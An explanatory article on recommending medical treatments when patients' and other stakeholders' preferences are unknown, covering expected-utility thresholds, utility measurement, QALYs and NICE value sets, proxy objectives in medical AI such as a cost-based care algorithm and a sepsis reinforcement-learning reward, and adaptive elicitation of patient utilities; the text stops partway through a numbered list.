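# Treatment recommendation without a precise objective: modelling the unknown preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers

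## Why recommending a treatment has no precisely stated objective

A treatment recommendation is advice that one treatment would suit a particular patient better than the alternatives. Doctors give this advice in consultations, and panels of specialists write it into guidelines. Researchers have also tried to compute it. *Decision Theory in Medicine* traces the first clinical uses of the mathematics of choice to work by Ledley and Lusted in 1959.

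Anyone who recommends a treatment, or writes a program to do so, needs the probability of each outcome under each option. They also need a way to weigh the outcomes against each other, since treatments usually differ in more than one respect. Medical evidence supplies only the probabilities. A large enough trial can show that an operation kills three patients in ten, but not whether that risk is worth accepting for a better chance of full recovery, because the answer depends on who is being asked to accept it.

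### Probabilities and weights

*Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (Makins, 2023) describes a doctor who cannot tell whether a patient has "examplitis", a made-up disease that is mostly harmless, or "caseopathy", another that is severe and disabling. One treatment cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis and has unpleasant side effects in everybody. The doctor should give it if the patient has caseopathy and withhold it if the patient has examplitis. The choice therefore depends on how likely caseopathy is and on how bad its symptoms are compared with the side effects. A better diagnostic test would help the doctor judge the first of these but not the second.

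Doctors often make such choices by treating once the probability of disease passes a threshold. Pauker and Kassirer gave formulas for these thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In the simplest case, where no further test is available, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy one is. The threshold is 10% if B is nine times H, and 50% if they are equal. B and H are differences in how good the results are for somebody, so medical facts alone don't settle them. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of prostate biopsy. A younger man with school-age children may badly want any lethal cancer found early, which argues for a low threshold, while a man who dislikes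 invasive procedures would want a higher one. According to Stanford HAI (the university's institute for human-centred AI), Creel and colleagues argue that the threshold for turning an AI system's probability into a medical decision should come from the specific patient's values.

An *outcome* is a state that a patient may be in after a treatment. A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes, including how much risk they would accept to get one rather than another. A *utility* is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome, here from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Someone who gives a state of health a utility of 0.7 considers it as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The orthodox rule is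 to choose the option with the highest expected utility, and Makins calls this rule the basis of the tools of medical decision analysis. An *objective* is what designers build a system to maximise, whether they write it as a goal, a score or a reward. A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests the decision affects.

Guideline writers already accept that evidence alone does not yield a recommendation. GRADE is a widely used method for moving from evidence to recommendations, and Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, asks its users to state the values and preferences behind each recommendation. The panel for the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* on the chronic failure of transplanted lungs graded its recommendations partly on "assumptions about the relative importance of outcomes". A conditional recommendation in that guideline means that most informed people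 would choose the advised course but a substantial number would not. The panel therefore had to assume some weighting of outcomes, knowing that it would be wrong for some readers.

### A case with one missing number

A hypothetical patient is seriously ill and can have either surgery or medical care (drugs and monitoring without an operation). The patient may recover, die, or survive in a dependent state, needing other people's help every day.

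| | Recovery | Dependent survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with surgery | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability with medical care | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Utility | 1 | u | 0 |

Suppose the probabilities are exactly right, which is more than any real doctor can count on. The expected utilities are then:

- Surgery: 0.60 × 1 + 0.10 × u + 0.30 × 0 = 0.60 + 0.10u
- Medical care: 0.20 × 1 + 0.75 × u + 0.05 × 0 = 0.20 + 0.75u

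Surgery and medical care are equally good when 0.40 = 0.65u, which happens when u is about 0.615. Surgery is better if u is lower, and medical care is better if it is higher.

The figure of 0.615 comes from comparing the outcomes of the two treatments for 100 such patients. Medical care would leave 75 alive and dependent, and surgery only 10. Surgery in effect moves 65 people out of dependent survival, adding 40 to the recovered and 25 to the dead. Choosing surgery therefore amounts to swapping dependent survival for a gamble with a 40/65 (0.615) chance of recovery and a 25/65 chance of death. A patient who would take that gamble should have the operation.

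Suppose two patients have the same illness and the same trial data applies to both, but one gives dependent survival a utility of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.9. For the first, surgery has an expected utility of 0.63 and medical care 0.425, so surgery is the right recommendation. For the second, the figures are 0.69 and 0.875, so medical care is. Anyone who builds a system that maximises expected utility and recommends surgery to both has set u below 0.615, even if they never wrote the number down.

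In *Solid Recommendations from Soft Numbers*, Nease and Bonduelle (1987) worked out thresholds of this kind for a disease with the outcomes cured, diseased and dead. They called the threshold u* and advised forgoing treatment when the patient's utility for the diseased state is above it. The method appealed to them because the analyst doesn't have to measure the utility accurately. If a patient can only say "well above 0.8", that is enough to decide the surgery case. A small error near the threshold also matters little, since at u = 0.6 the two options score 0.66 and 0.65. The method is less helpful when a patient's answers vary between 0.4 and 0.8.

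Surgery has the wider spread of results, with much higher chances of both recovery and death. On the definition above, a person's utilities already reflect their willingness to gamble, but Makins reports that a growing number of theorists treat attitude to risk as separate from how good and how likely the outcomes are. If they are right, a patient with u = 0.55 might refuse surgery without making a mistake, and the system would lack information about the patient's attitude to risk as well as their utilities.

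### Russell's statement of the problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses treatment recommendation to illustrate a general fault in how his field builds machines. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that achieve it. This works for Go, where the rules define winning. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, recalls that AI researchers in the 1980s accepted that a system must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but still assumed that it knew the objective perfectly. He thinks this assumption is plainly false for treatment recommendation, because nobody knows at the start of each case what the relevant people prefer, including "patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems, taxpayers, and so on".

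The objective can differ from case to case. A Go program can use one definition of winning for every game, but the two patients in the surgery case would need different definitions of a good outcome, and a system given either case for the first time has no way to determine which definition applies.

At least one builder of a medical system saw the problem early and acted on it, which qualifies Russell's history. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, describes Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists identify more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes from tissue samples. Pathfinder had a precise objective, given by a typical patient's utilities for every combination of actual disease and diagnosis. (Mistaking mononucleosis for Hodgkin's disease means painful treatment for a cancer the patient doesn't have, and the reverse mistake can be fatal.) The program used these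 utilities to suggest which feature of the tissue to examine next, but Heckerman did not allow it to name a diagnosis while more than one disease remained possible. He wrote that preferences vary among patients, and that he had found the diagnoses somewhat sensitive to the utilities, unlike the suggestions about what to examine.

Some medical decisions do have a clear objective. In *Medicine and Well-Being*, Groll discusses a man of forty with a gangrenous toe who could die unless surgeons amputate it. Groll sees no real doubt that, other things being equal, living without a toe is better for the man than dying, though he adds that this is common knowledge and owes nothing to medical training. Whether the man may refuse is a separate question. When nearly every plausible set of preferences favours the same option, a system does not need to know which set the patient has. Russell's point matters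 for choices like the earlier surgery case, where reasonable people fall on both sides of the threshold.

### What the people on Russell's list care about

Patients usually care about how long they will live, what state they will be in, and what the treatment will put them through. Relatives want the patient to live and not to suffer. If the patient survives but needs daily help, relatives may also be the ones who provide it, so u partly describes their own next ten years.

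Doctors mostly want what is good for the patient, but other things also influence them. According to Makins, numerous studies have found that doctors' own attitudes to risk affect their clinical decisions. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, Elwyn (2012) warns of the natural tendency to think that the right treatment is the one the doctor specialises in or the hospital delivers in high volume. Hospitals need to fill their beds and operating theatres, but also to ration them. Insurers care about how much a treatment costs and how predictable that cost is. Where taxpayers pay, they have an interest in the total bill and in what the same money would do for other patients. Guyatt treats costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary considerations that matter most from the perspective of a whole population.

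When no one has established what the patient wants, these other interests may determine the treatment. In England in 2010, the rate at which doctors widened narrowed heart arteries in patients with stable angina varied almost tenfold across 152 local health trusts. Elwyn attributes such variation to uncertainty about what treatments do and what patients want, and says the local supply of resources strongly influences decisions when doctors face either kind of uncertainty. The figures alone do not show how much each cause contributed to the tenfold range.

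### Four reasons why the objective may be missing

A system could lack a value for u in several different situations. These would look the same to an outside observer, but what would help in one is useless in another.

The simplest reason is that the patient has a clear preference but the system doesn't know it, which can be remedied by asking the patient. Doctors often don't know the patient's preference either, and don't realise it. According to figures in Elwyn, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, compared with 59% of patients who did. *Quantified patient preferences for lifestyle intervention programs for diabetes prevention* cites systematic reviews in which most studies found a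 similar gap between patients and physicians.

Asking patients what they want helps less if they have not formed a preference. *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation* (2020) gives the example of a drug that makes 24 hours of nausea and vomiting less likely but carries a one-in-100,000 risk of a fatal heart rhythm disturbance, and raises the question of how anyone is to weigh one against the other. Most people have never had a reason to work that out. In the surgery case, few patients have lived in a dependent state, and Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* cites evidence that people mispredict how they will feel in future states of health and how far they will adapt to them. Russell thinks models of machines that learn what people want can be extended to people who do not know their own preferences,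 but he considers the way preferences change with experience an open problem.

Patients can change their minds about a treatment even when their preferences about outcomes are already formed. Elwyn cites a Toronto trial in which 58% of patients with stable angina preferred surgery when given a decision aid, a tool that explains the options, compared with 75% of those not given one. Many of these patients may have ranked the outcomes the same way all along but been wrong about which treatment led to which outcome. A system designed to elicit preferences about outcomes, and to supply the probabilities itself, might have obtained the same answers with or without the aid.

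Stakeholders' preferences can also conflict, even when all of them are known and settled. *Patients, Primary Care, and Policy* (2019), a simulation study of general practice, gives a modest example. Patients with an acute illness want to see their preferred doctor as soon as possible, while doctors want to use their time efficiently and avoid overtime. A doctor who held back enough appointments to satisfy every urgent request would waste much of the day. In the surgery case, the patient might put u at 0.8 while a son, certain that his father would hate such a life, puts it at 0.4. More data about either of them will not produce a single objective. Somebody has to decide whose view counts and whether it counts alone, and Russell's list of stakeholders does not settle either question.

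The last possibility is that the goods at stake have no common scale. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020) argues that a doctor cannot reduce a patient's treatment to one "health objective value", as a credit score does for credit. Even a blood test reports many measurements, and the doctor tries to bring them into normal ranges that differ from patient to patient. This argument shows only that doctors do not work from a single number, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion. A defender of utilities can reply with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, summarised by Russell, that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, however they actually make decisions. But one of those conditions is that, given any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. A patient who finds independence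 and length of life incomparable does not meet this condition, so for that patient there would be no u to discover.

### Three answers

There are three main proposals for how a system should handle the lack of a precise objective. The first is to state one anyway, using values measured in surveys, for instance by counting quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by a utility for the person's state of health. The second is to treat each patient's preferences as unknown, assign probabilities to what they might be, and revise those probabilities based on what people say and do. The third is to have the system only estimate what will happen, while patients weigh the outcomes and public money is divided through public procedures.

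## The case for stating the objective from measured values

Decision analysts and health economists can accept nearly everything Russell says about treatment recommendation and still want a stated objective, because every recommendation implies one. The surgery case showed this for u, the utility of dependent survival. The analysts would rather ask people what u is, write the answer down and let others argue with it.

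### What a written number makes possible

Hidden value judgements are hard to correct because people mistake them for technical choices. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, give the example of an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Doctors use the estimate to decide who is eligible for a transplant and to set doses of many drugs. The equation's designers aimed for accuracy, meaning agreement with a more laborious measurement, and guidelines recommended adjusting for race because this made the estimates more accurate. In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for transplants. A national task force later recommended an equation that leaves out race, to balance accuracy against fairness.

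Critics can examine an explicit judgement in detail, whereas nobody formally checks a doctor's hunch that dependence is worse than death. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, relies on published tables of utilities. It turned down a 2018 table for England after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. According to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), NICE asked for a new study with stricter checks throughout.

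The same stated utilities also apply to everyone in the same state of health. A treatment that lets a person walk again counts as much for a prisoner as for a banker, and a patient who argues well gets no extra weight. Doctors who rely on intuition don't guarantee this equality, and according to Elwyn's figures they often misjudge what their patients care about most.

### Two ways to measure a utility

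The *standard gamble* follows from the definition of utility. An interviewer describes dependent survival and offers a choice between ten years in that state for certain and a gamble that gives ten years in full health with probability p and immediate death with probability 1 − p. Suppose a patient accepts the gamble at p = 0.95 and refuses it at 0.5. The interviewer then tries values in between, and the patient accepts at 0.85, refuses at 0.65 and cannot choose at 0.75. With full health at 1 and death at 0, u equals the gamble's expected utility at that point, which is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75.

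The *time trade-off* measures u without using chance. The same patient now chooses between ten years of dependent survival and a shorter time, x years, in full health. If the patient is indifferent when x is 5, then ten years at u are worth as much as five years at 1, so 10u = 5 and u is 0.5.

Some states seem worse than death to a patient, and then no value of x will make the patient indifferent. Interviewers instead put ten years of full health before the ten bad years and ask how many healthy years alone would be as good as the whole sequence. An answer of six means 10 + 10u = 6, so u is −0.4. Health economists therefore fix 0 at being dead and allow negative values. In the surgery case death is the worst outcome, so the two scales coincide.

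An interviewer can also ask the patient to mark a health state on a line from 1 to 10. This is quick, but the patient doesn't have to give anything up for a better state, and Yu and colleagues note that such ratings handle uncertainty poorly.

### From utilities to QALYs

Utilities like these turn years of life into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). In an invented disease, patients on standard care live five years at a utility of 0.6, while patients on a new drug live four years at 0.8 and then two more at 0.5.

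- Standard care: 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 QALYs
- New drug: (4 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.5) = 4.2 QALYs

The drug adds 1.2 QALYs. If it costs £39,600 more than standard care, each extra QALY costs £33,000. Economists call this figure the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. Real appraisals also discount later years, but this example does not.

The total would be the same if the two bad years came first, or if the patient cared only about living to see a grandchild born in the sixth year. QALYs assume that a year in a given state is worth the same whenever it occurs, but many people don't value their lives that way.

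### Average values for a whole country

Interviewing every patient takes a long time, so appraisers usually use utilities obtained from the public. The EQ-5D is a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each of these, from no problems to extreme problems. A five-digit code records the answers, giving 3,125 possible states from 11111 (full health) to 55555 (the worst state). A *value set* converts each code into a utility, usually by starting at 1 and subtracting an amount for each problem.

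Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, work out these amounts for one invented respondent. The respondent says how bad slight, moderate and severe problems are, weighs the five areas against each other, and identifies a state as bad as being dead. Dependent survival might have the code 45522, which means severe trouble walking, inability to wash or dress, inability to do usual activities, slight pain and slight anxiety. This respondent's deductions for those problems are 0.27, 0.23, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.03. They leave a utility of 0.29, which would mean operating in the surgery case.

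A national value set does the same with averages. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, report 1,200 time trade-off interviews with a representative sample of UK adults. The interviews covered 102 of the health states, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest. The researchers excluded answers that participants marked as ones they would reconsider.

NICE requires utilities obtained by asking a representative sample of the public to choose between alternatives. The usual argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may become a patient. But most respondents have never lived in the health states they are valuing. If people adapt to disability better than they expect, the public will rate dependent survival lower than the people living with it do.

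### What a QALY may cost

A payer can use a value set to calculate how much health a treatment gains, but also has to decide how much to spend for that gain. NICE compares the cost per QALY with a threshold range. According to NICE, the range for its technology appraisals, which cover most new medicines, is now £25,000 to £35,000, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The change brings the invented drug, at £33,000, within the range.

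The reason for a threshold is that money spent on one patient is not available for another. NICE tells its committees to consider this, because every treatment they recommend displaces care elsewhere in the health service. Ideally the threshold would equal the cost of a QALY in the care that the health service gives up. A drug that cost more per QALY would take more health from other patients than it gave to the patients who received it.

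The recent increase was not based on a new estimate of that cost. It was announced on 1 December 2025 and was the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026) links the increase to a pharmaceutical agreement with the United States and gives 31 March 2026 as the date it took effect. NICE holds that the elected government should decide how much to spend in a service funded by general taxation. It expects the higher range to let it approve three to five more medicines a year.

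In *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision*, the health economist Rhiannon Tudor Edwards (2026) argues that the agreement is a bad bargain and puts its cost at around £3 billion. She cites York research suggesting that spending the same sum on prevention could generate 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as spending it on treatment. That is roughly £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £15,000 for treatment. If those figures are right, paying £33,000 for a QALY means giving up about two QALYs of other treatment. The figures are estimates in an opinion article and depend heavily on which services would lose money, but the argument is possible only because the threshold is public.

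So the threshold represents taxpayers' preferences only in the sense that they elected the people who set it. It is not based on a survey of what taxpayers would pay for a QALY. The value set is based on a survey, and NICE then adjusts the result for other things people may care about. It can multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 when a disease is especially severe. At 1.7, the invented drug's gain would count as 2.04 QALYs and its cost per QALY would fall to about £19,400. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000, which the recent change did not affect.

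Two decisions from September 2026 show how much depends on these figures. *AstraZeneca-Brustkrebsmittel Enhertu wird nun auch in England bezahlt* (Calatayud, 2026) reports that NICE recommended Enhertu, a breast cancer drug that about 1,000 patients a year could receive. A committee had earlier rejected it on price, and the parties reached an agreement after NICE's methods changed. In the same month, NICE published draft guidance against lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV. *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (Bone, 2026) reports that NICE accepted that the injection reduces the risk of HIV more than preventive pills do, but did not consider it a cost-effective use of NHS money.

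### One patient, two utilities

The patient interviewed earlier gave dependent survival a utility of 0.75 in the standard gamble and 0.5 in the time trade-off. Medical care is better with the first figure (0.76 to 0.68), and surgery is better with the second (0.65 to 0.58). The patient's condition and the medical evidence are the same in both cases, so the interviewer's choice of method determines the treatment.

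Invented numbers prove nothing about real patients, but researchers do commonly get higher values from the standard gamble. Han Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, traces much of the gap to the way people treat probabilities. The calculation from the standard gamble assumes that a 75% chance counts for exactly 0.75 in a person's thinking. Experiments suggest that most people give a chance of that size less weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, described the weight w that people give to a probability p of a gain with the formula

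w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61. At p = 0.75 this gives about 0.57. A patient who weighs chances like this and is indifferent at 0.75 values dependent survival at only 0.57, so the standard gamble has overstated it by 0.18.

The time trade-off can err in the opposite direction. It assumes that five years are worth exactly half as much as ten. If distant years matter less to the patient, the first five might be worth 57% of the ten, and the answer of five years would then also imply a utility of 0.57. A single preference can therefore produce both answers. Bleichrodt argues that the time trade-off contains biases in both directions that partly cancel, which would make it the safer of the two methods, though he does not claim that they cancel in any particular patient.

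Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed correcting people's answers for these known distortions before using them. In the example, the correction gives 0.57, which favours surgery by 0.66 to 0.63. But Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 0.61 is a median from a small group of students choosing between sums of money, and a patient facing an operation may be quite different.

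There is also a deeper disagreement about whether the correction is an improvement. The correction treats the patient's reluctance to gamble as a mistake. On the view Makins describes, attitude to risk is separate from how good the outcomes are and may be reasonable. If so, the analyst would be removing something the patient cares about and recommending an operation that the patient was inclined to refuse when asked directly about a gamble. Further measurement probably couldn't settle this, since both sides can agree on every answer the patient gives.

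Answers also depend on how interviewers word the question, but these differences don't matter for a patient whose answers all fall on the same side of 0.615.

### New values for the same health

A recent change in England is a large test of how far recommendations depend on the value set. Until 2026, NICE used utilities measured in the early 1990s with an older version of the questionnaire, which had three levels for each problem. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, reports that NICE has adopted the new five-level values.

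*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) replaced the old utilities with new ones in the economic models from 39 past NICE decisions and changed nothing else. Utilities rose in nearly every case, and they rose most for the worst health states, so the gap between severe and mild illness shrank.

A simple example shows why this helps some drugs and hurts others. Suppose the utility of an illness rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and that of the treated state from 0.8 to 0.85. A year of extra life with the illness is now worth 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.5. A year of relief from it is worth 0.2 instead of 0.3. Biz and colleagues found this pattern in the real decisions:

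| Type of medicine | Decisions | Mean change in QALYs gained | Mean change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | up 12.5% | down 11.1% |
| Other diseases, quality of life only | 11 | down 37.5% | up 61.4% |

The remaining 11 decisions concerned medicines that also extend life, but for other diseases. Seven became more cost-effective and four became less so. A 61% increase would raise the cost of a migraine drug from £20,000 per QALY, which is below the current range, to about £32,000, which is near the top of it.

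The old values would also have determined the recommendation for many patients in the surgery case. They included an extra deduction of 0.269 for any state with an extreme problem, such as being unable to wash or dress. Biz and colleagues count 211 such states, and 210 of them have a utility below 0.5. Since the threshold for surgery was 0.615, a system using the old values would have recommended it to almost everyone whose dependence included an extreme problem. The new values are higher on average, so some of those recommendations could reverse.

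A shift in public preferences explains part of the change. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, describes anxiety, depression and usual activities becoming more important relative to mobility and self-care. But Biz and colleagues also point to differences in the participants, the interview method and the statistical model. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 61% to changing preferences.

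A defender of explicit values would say the episode supports using them. NICE published the likely effects before it adopted the new set, listed conditions whose treatments would look worse, including migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, and invited objections. It acknowledged that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. Those patients can at least find out which number changed, although the decision that affects them still rests partly on a choice of statistical model.

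### When the average is wrong for the patient

Suppose half the patients in the surgery case give dependent survival a utility of 0.3 and half give it 0.9. The average is 0.6, although no patient's utility is near that. Because 0.6 is just below the threshold, a system using the average recommends surgery to everyone, which is wrong for half of them.

Cowen and colleagues looked for this problem in a real decision in *The danger of applying group-level utilities in decision analyses of the treatment of localized prostate cancer in individual patients* (1998). Surgery for early prostate cancer may prolong life but can leave a man impotent or incontinent, and men differ widely in how much they mind. The researchers ran a decision model with each man's own utilities and again with the group's average. For a substantial share of the men, the best treatment under the average utilities was not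 the best under their own.

Dividing patients into smaller demographic groups doesn't help much. Schneider and colleagues built a personal value set for each of 874 people in the UK and found that preferences varied greatly, but demographic characteristics explained only a small part of the variation. A system could infer little about a patient's preferences from the fact that she is a 70-year-old woman with children.

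Defenders of average utilities answer that these averages are meant for decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a health service should fund a drug. For such decisions the average does have a mathematical justification, provided that it makes sense to add one person's utility to another's. The expected utility of each option is a straight-line function of u, so the option that is best at the average u also has the highest average expected utility. In the divided group, the average expected utility is 0.66 if everyone has surgery and 0.65 if everyone has medical care.

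In the same example, giving each patient the treatment that fits their own utilities scores an average of (0.63 + 0.875)/2, or about 0.75. A system that applies the national average to individuals therefore loses 0.09 per patient, far more than the 0.01 it gains by choosing correctly between the two uniform policies. This seems a decisive objection to using a value set for personal recommendations, but it doesn't apply to using one for funding decisions.

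Economists can also measure the preferences of individuals. Devlin, Shah and Mulhern (2018), in *A New Valuation Method*, piloted interviews that ask people directly how important each aspect of health is to them, and judged the approach feasible. Schneider and colleagues turned the idea into an online survey that produced a value set for each respondent. These value sets correctly predicted 78% of the choices that respondents made between pairs of health states in a separate part of the survey. The choices were hypothetical and made minutes later by the same people, so this figure may overstate the method's accuracy.

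### Systems that optimise a stand-in

Value sets come from people who had to trade one thing for another. Builders of learning systems have often used whatever the hospital's records already contained to define the objective. Two well-known cases from before 2020 show what can go wrong with this approach.

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Although that is broadly true, Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they have worse access to care.

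The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified, and would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had had an equal chance. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it met the standard its builders had set.

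The researchers then trained new versions on the same data with different targets. Changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1% when the target was total cost to 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The "AI Clinician" had a target much closer to what patients want. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the most reward. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The program learned from about 17,000 admissions in one American database, and the researchers tested it on about 79,000 from another. It sorted patients' conditions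 into 750 states and, every four hours, chose among 25 combinations of doses. In the training data, the reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

In the test records, deaths were least frequent among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program would have chosen. This is weaker evidence for the program than it seems, because patients who needed unusual doses may have been sicker in ways the data did not capture.

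The reward is a separate problem that would remain even if the program's predictions were perfect. In the surgery case, medical care leaves 95% of patients alive and surgery 70%. With the AI Clinician's reward, medical care scores 95 − 5 = 90 and surgery scores 70 − 30 = 40. Because a reward for survival alone sets u at 1, the program would recommend medical care to every patient, including one who would much rather risk death than live in a dependent state.

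An analyst would reply that Komorowski and colleagues chose the wrong number to maximise, and that anyone can see this because they published the reward. The obvious repair is to replace survival with QALYs, but the designers would often lack the quality-of-life weights to calculate them, because hospital databases record deaths much more reliably than whether a survivor can wash and dress a year later.

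Other researchers have added rewards for measurements that the records do contain. Raghu and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, rewarded survival, improvements in organ function, and improvements in lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The extra rewards give a program more frequent feedback, but they also add more stand-ins, each with a weight that the designers choose. A patient has reason to care about lactate only as a sign of something else.

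More recently, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to decide only when to add the drug vasopressin for patients whose blood pressure stays dangerously low. Under the learned rule, 87% of patients would have received it, compared with the 31% who received it from their doctors. Among more than 10,000 patients in other datasets, those whose treatment matched the rule had about 19% lower odds of death after adjustment. As with the AI Clinician, this evidence comes from past records, not a randomised trial. The outcome was death in hospital, so a survivor who would need daily help for life counted the same as one who went home well.

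## The case for treating a patient's utilities as unknown quantities

A hospital can know something about a patient's utilities before anyone has spoken to her. Interviews with earlier patients who had the same illness can show which values of u are common and which are rare. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, proposed building this knowledge into the program that gives the advice. Their program starts with probabilities for all the utilities a new patient might have, rather than one fixed set. It then asks her questions and stops when more answers would hardly improve its recommendation.

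In statistics, a utility treated this way is a *random variable*, a quantity whose value is uncertain but whose possible values have known probabilities. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the program assigns before the patient answers any questions, and the *posterior* is the set it assigns afterwards.

### What an answer is worth

In the divided group from the surgery case, half the patients have a u of 0.3 and half have 0.9. If the program doesn't ask the next patient which kind she is, it recommends surgery, which has an expected score of 0.66 against 0.65 for the alternative. If it asks first and she answers correctly, she gets the treatment that suits her, and the expected score is 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.7525. The *value of information* is the improvement from her answer, here 0.7525 − 0.66 = 0.0925. To achieve the same improvement, a surgeon would have to turn about nine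 deaths in every hundred operations into full recoveries.

The average loss from not asking is the same figure. If the program goes straight to surgery, a patient with u = 0.3 loses nothing and a patient with u = 0.9 loses 0.875 − 0.69 = 0.185, which averages to 0.0925.

If patients get one answer in ten wrong, the value of the answer falls to 0.073. The answer is worth nothing if it cannot change the recommendation. For example, if the two possible values were 0.7 and 0.9, the program would be just as unsure which kind of patient it was advising, but medical care would be better for both kinds.

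### When uncertainty can be averaged away

Expected utility is linear in u, so a program that used only the average, 0.6, would compute the same two scores and make the same choice. Keeping track of the whole distribution may therefore seem pointless.

Russell accepts this when nothing can resolve the uncertainty. If the patient is unconscious, has left no instructions and has no relatives, a program with u fixed at 0.6 gives the same advice as one that models both kinds of patient. But he points out that the two programs can differ when further evidence about preferences may arrive. If the patient is awake, the program with the fixed value will calculate that a question is worth nothing, because it treats u as already known. It will recommend surgery without asking and forgo the 0.0925. It also could not use a preference that the patient volunteered.

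Russell therefore thinks the two designs differ mainly in the information about preferences that the machine gets while it is running. He would have it learn from everything a person does, whereas Chajewska and colleagues relied on answers to questions.

### Prenatal testing

Real decisions can involve many unknown utilities. Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on a model of prenatal testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. A woman first chooses either no test or one of the two diagnostic tests then available, and later decides whether to end the pregnancy. In the model, chorionic villus sampling comes earlier in pregnancy and is more accurate than amniocentesis, but carries a higher risk of miscarriage. A miscarriage or termination may reduce her chances of a later pregnancy.

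Each outcome combines five facts: which test she had, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether she lost or ended the pregnancy, what she knew about the fetus, and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. The researchers discarded those that were impossible or very unlikely, which left more than 70.

*Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first published in 2000) reports that interviewers could measure the utilities of only about ten outcomes an hour, so the full set would take about seven hours. Clinicians had often avoided the problem by using one set of utilities for everybody. According to Chajewska and colleagues, this had led to the recommendation that all women over 35 should have a test.

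The chance of an abnormality rises with the mother's age, so the rule had some medical basis. But in the model the best choice also depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. A woman of 40 who would continue the pregnancy whatever the result would risk a miscarriage only to know in advance. A woman of 30 with different feelings might have good reason to want the test, even though the rule did not recommend it to her.

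### How the program chooses its questions

The program repeats four steps.

1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility under its current probabilities. A strategy states which test to have and what to do after each possible result.
2. It estimates the expected loss from stopping now and recommending that strategy.
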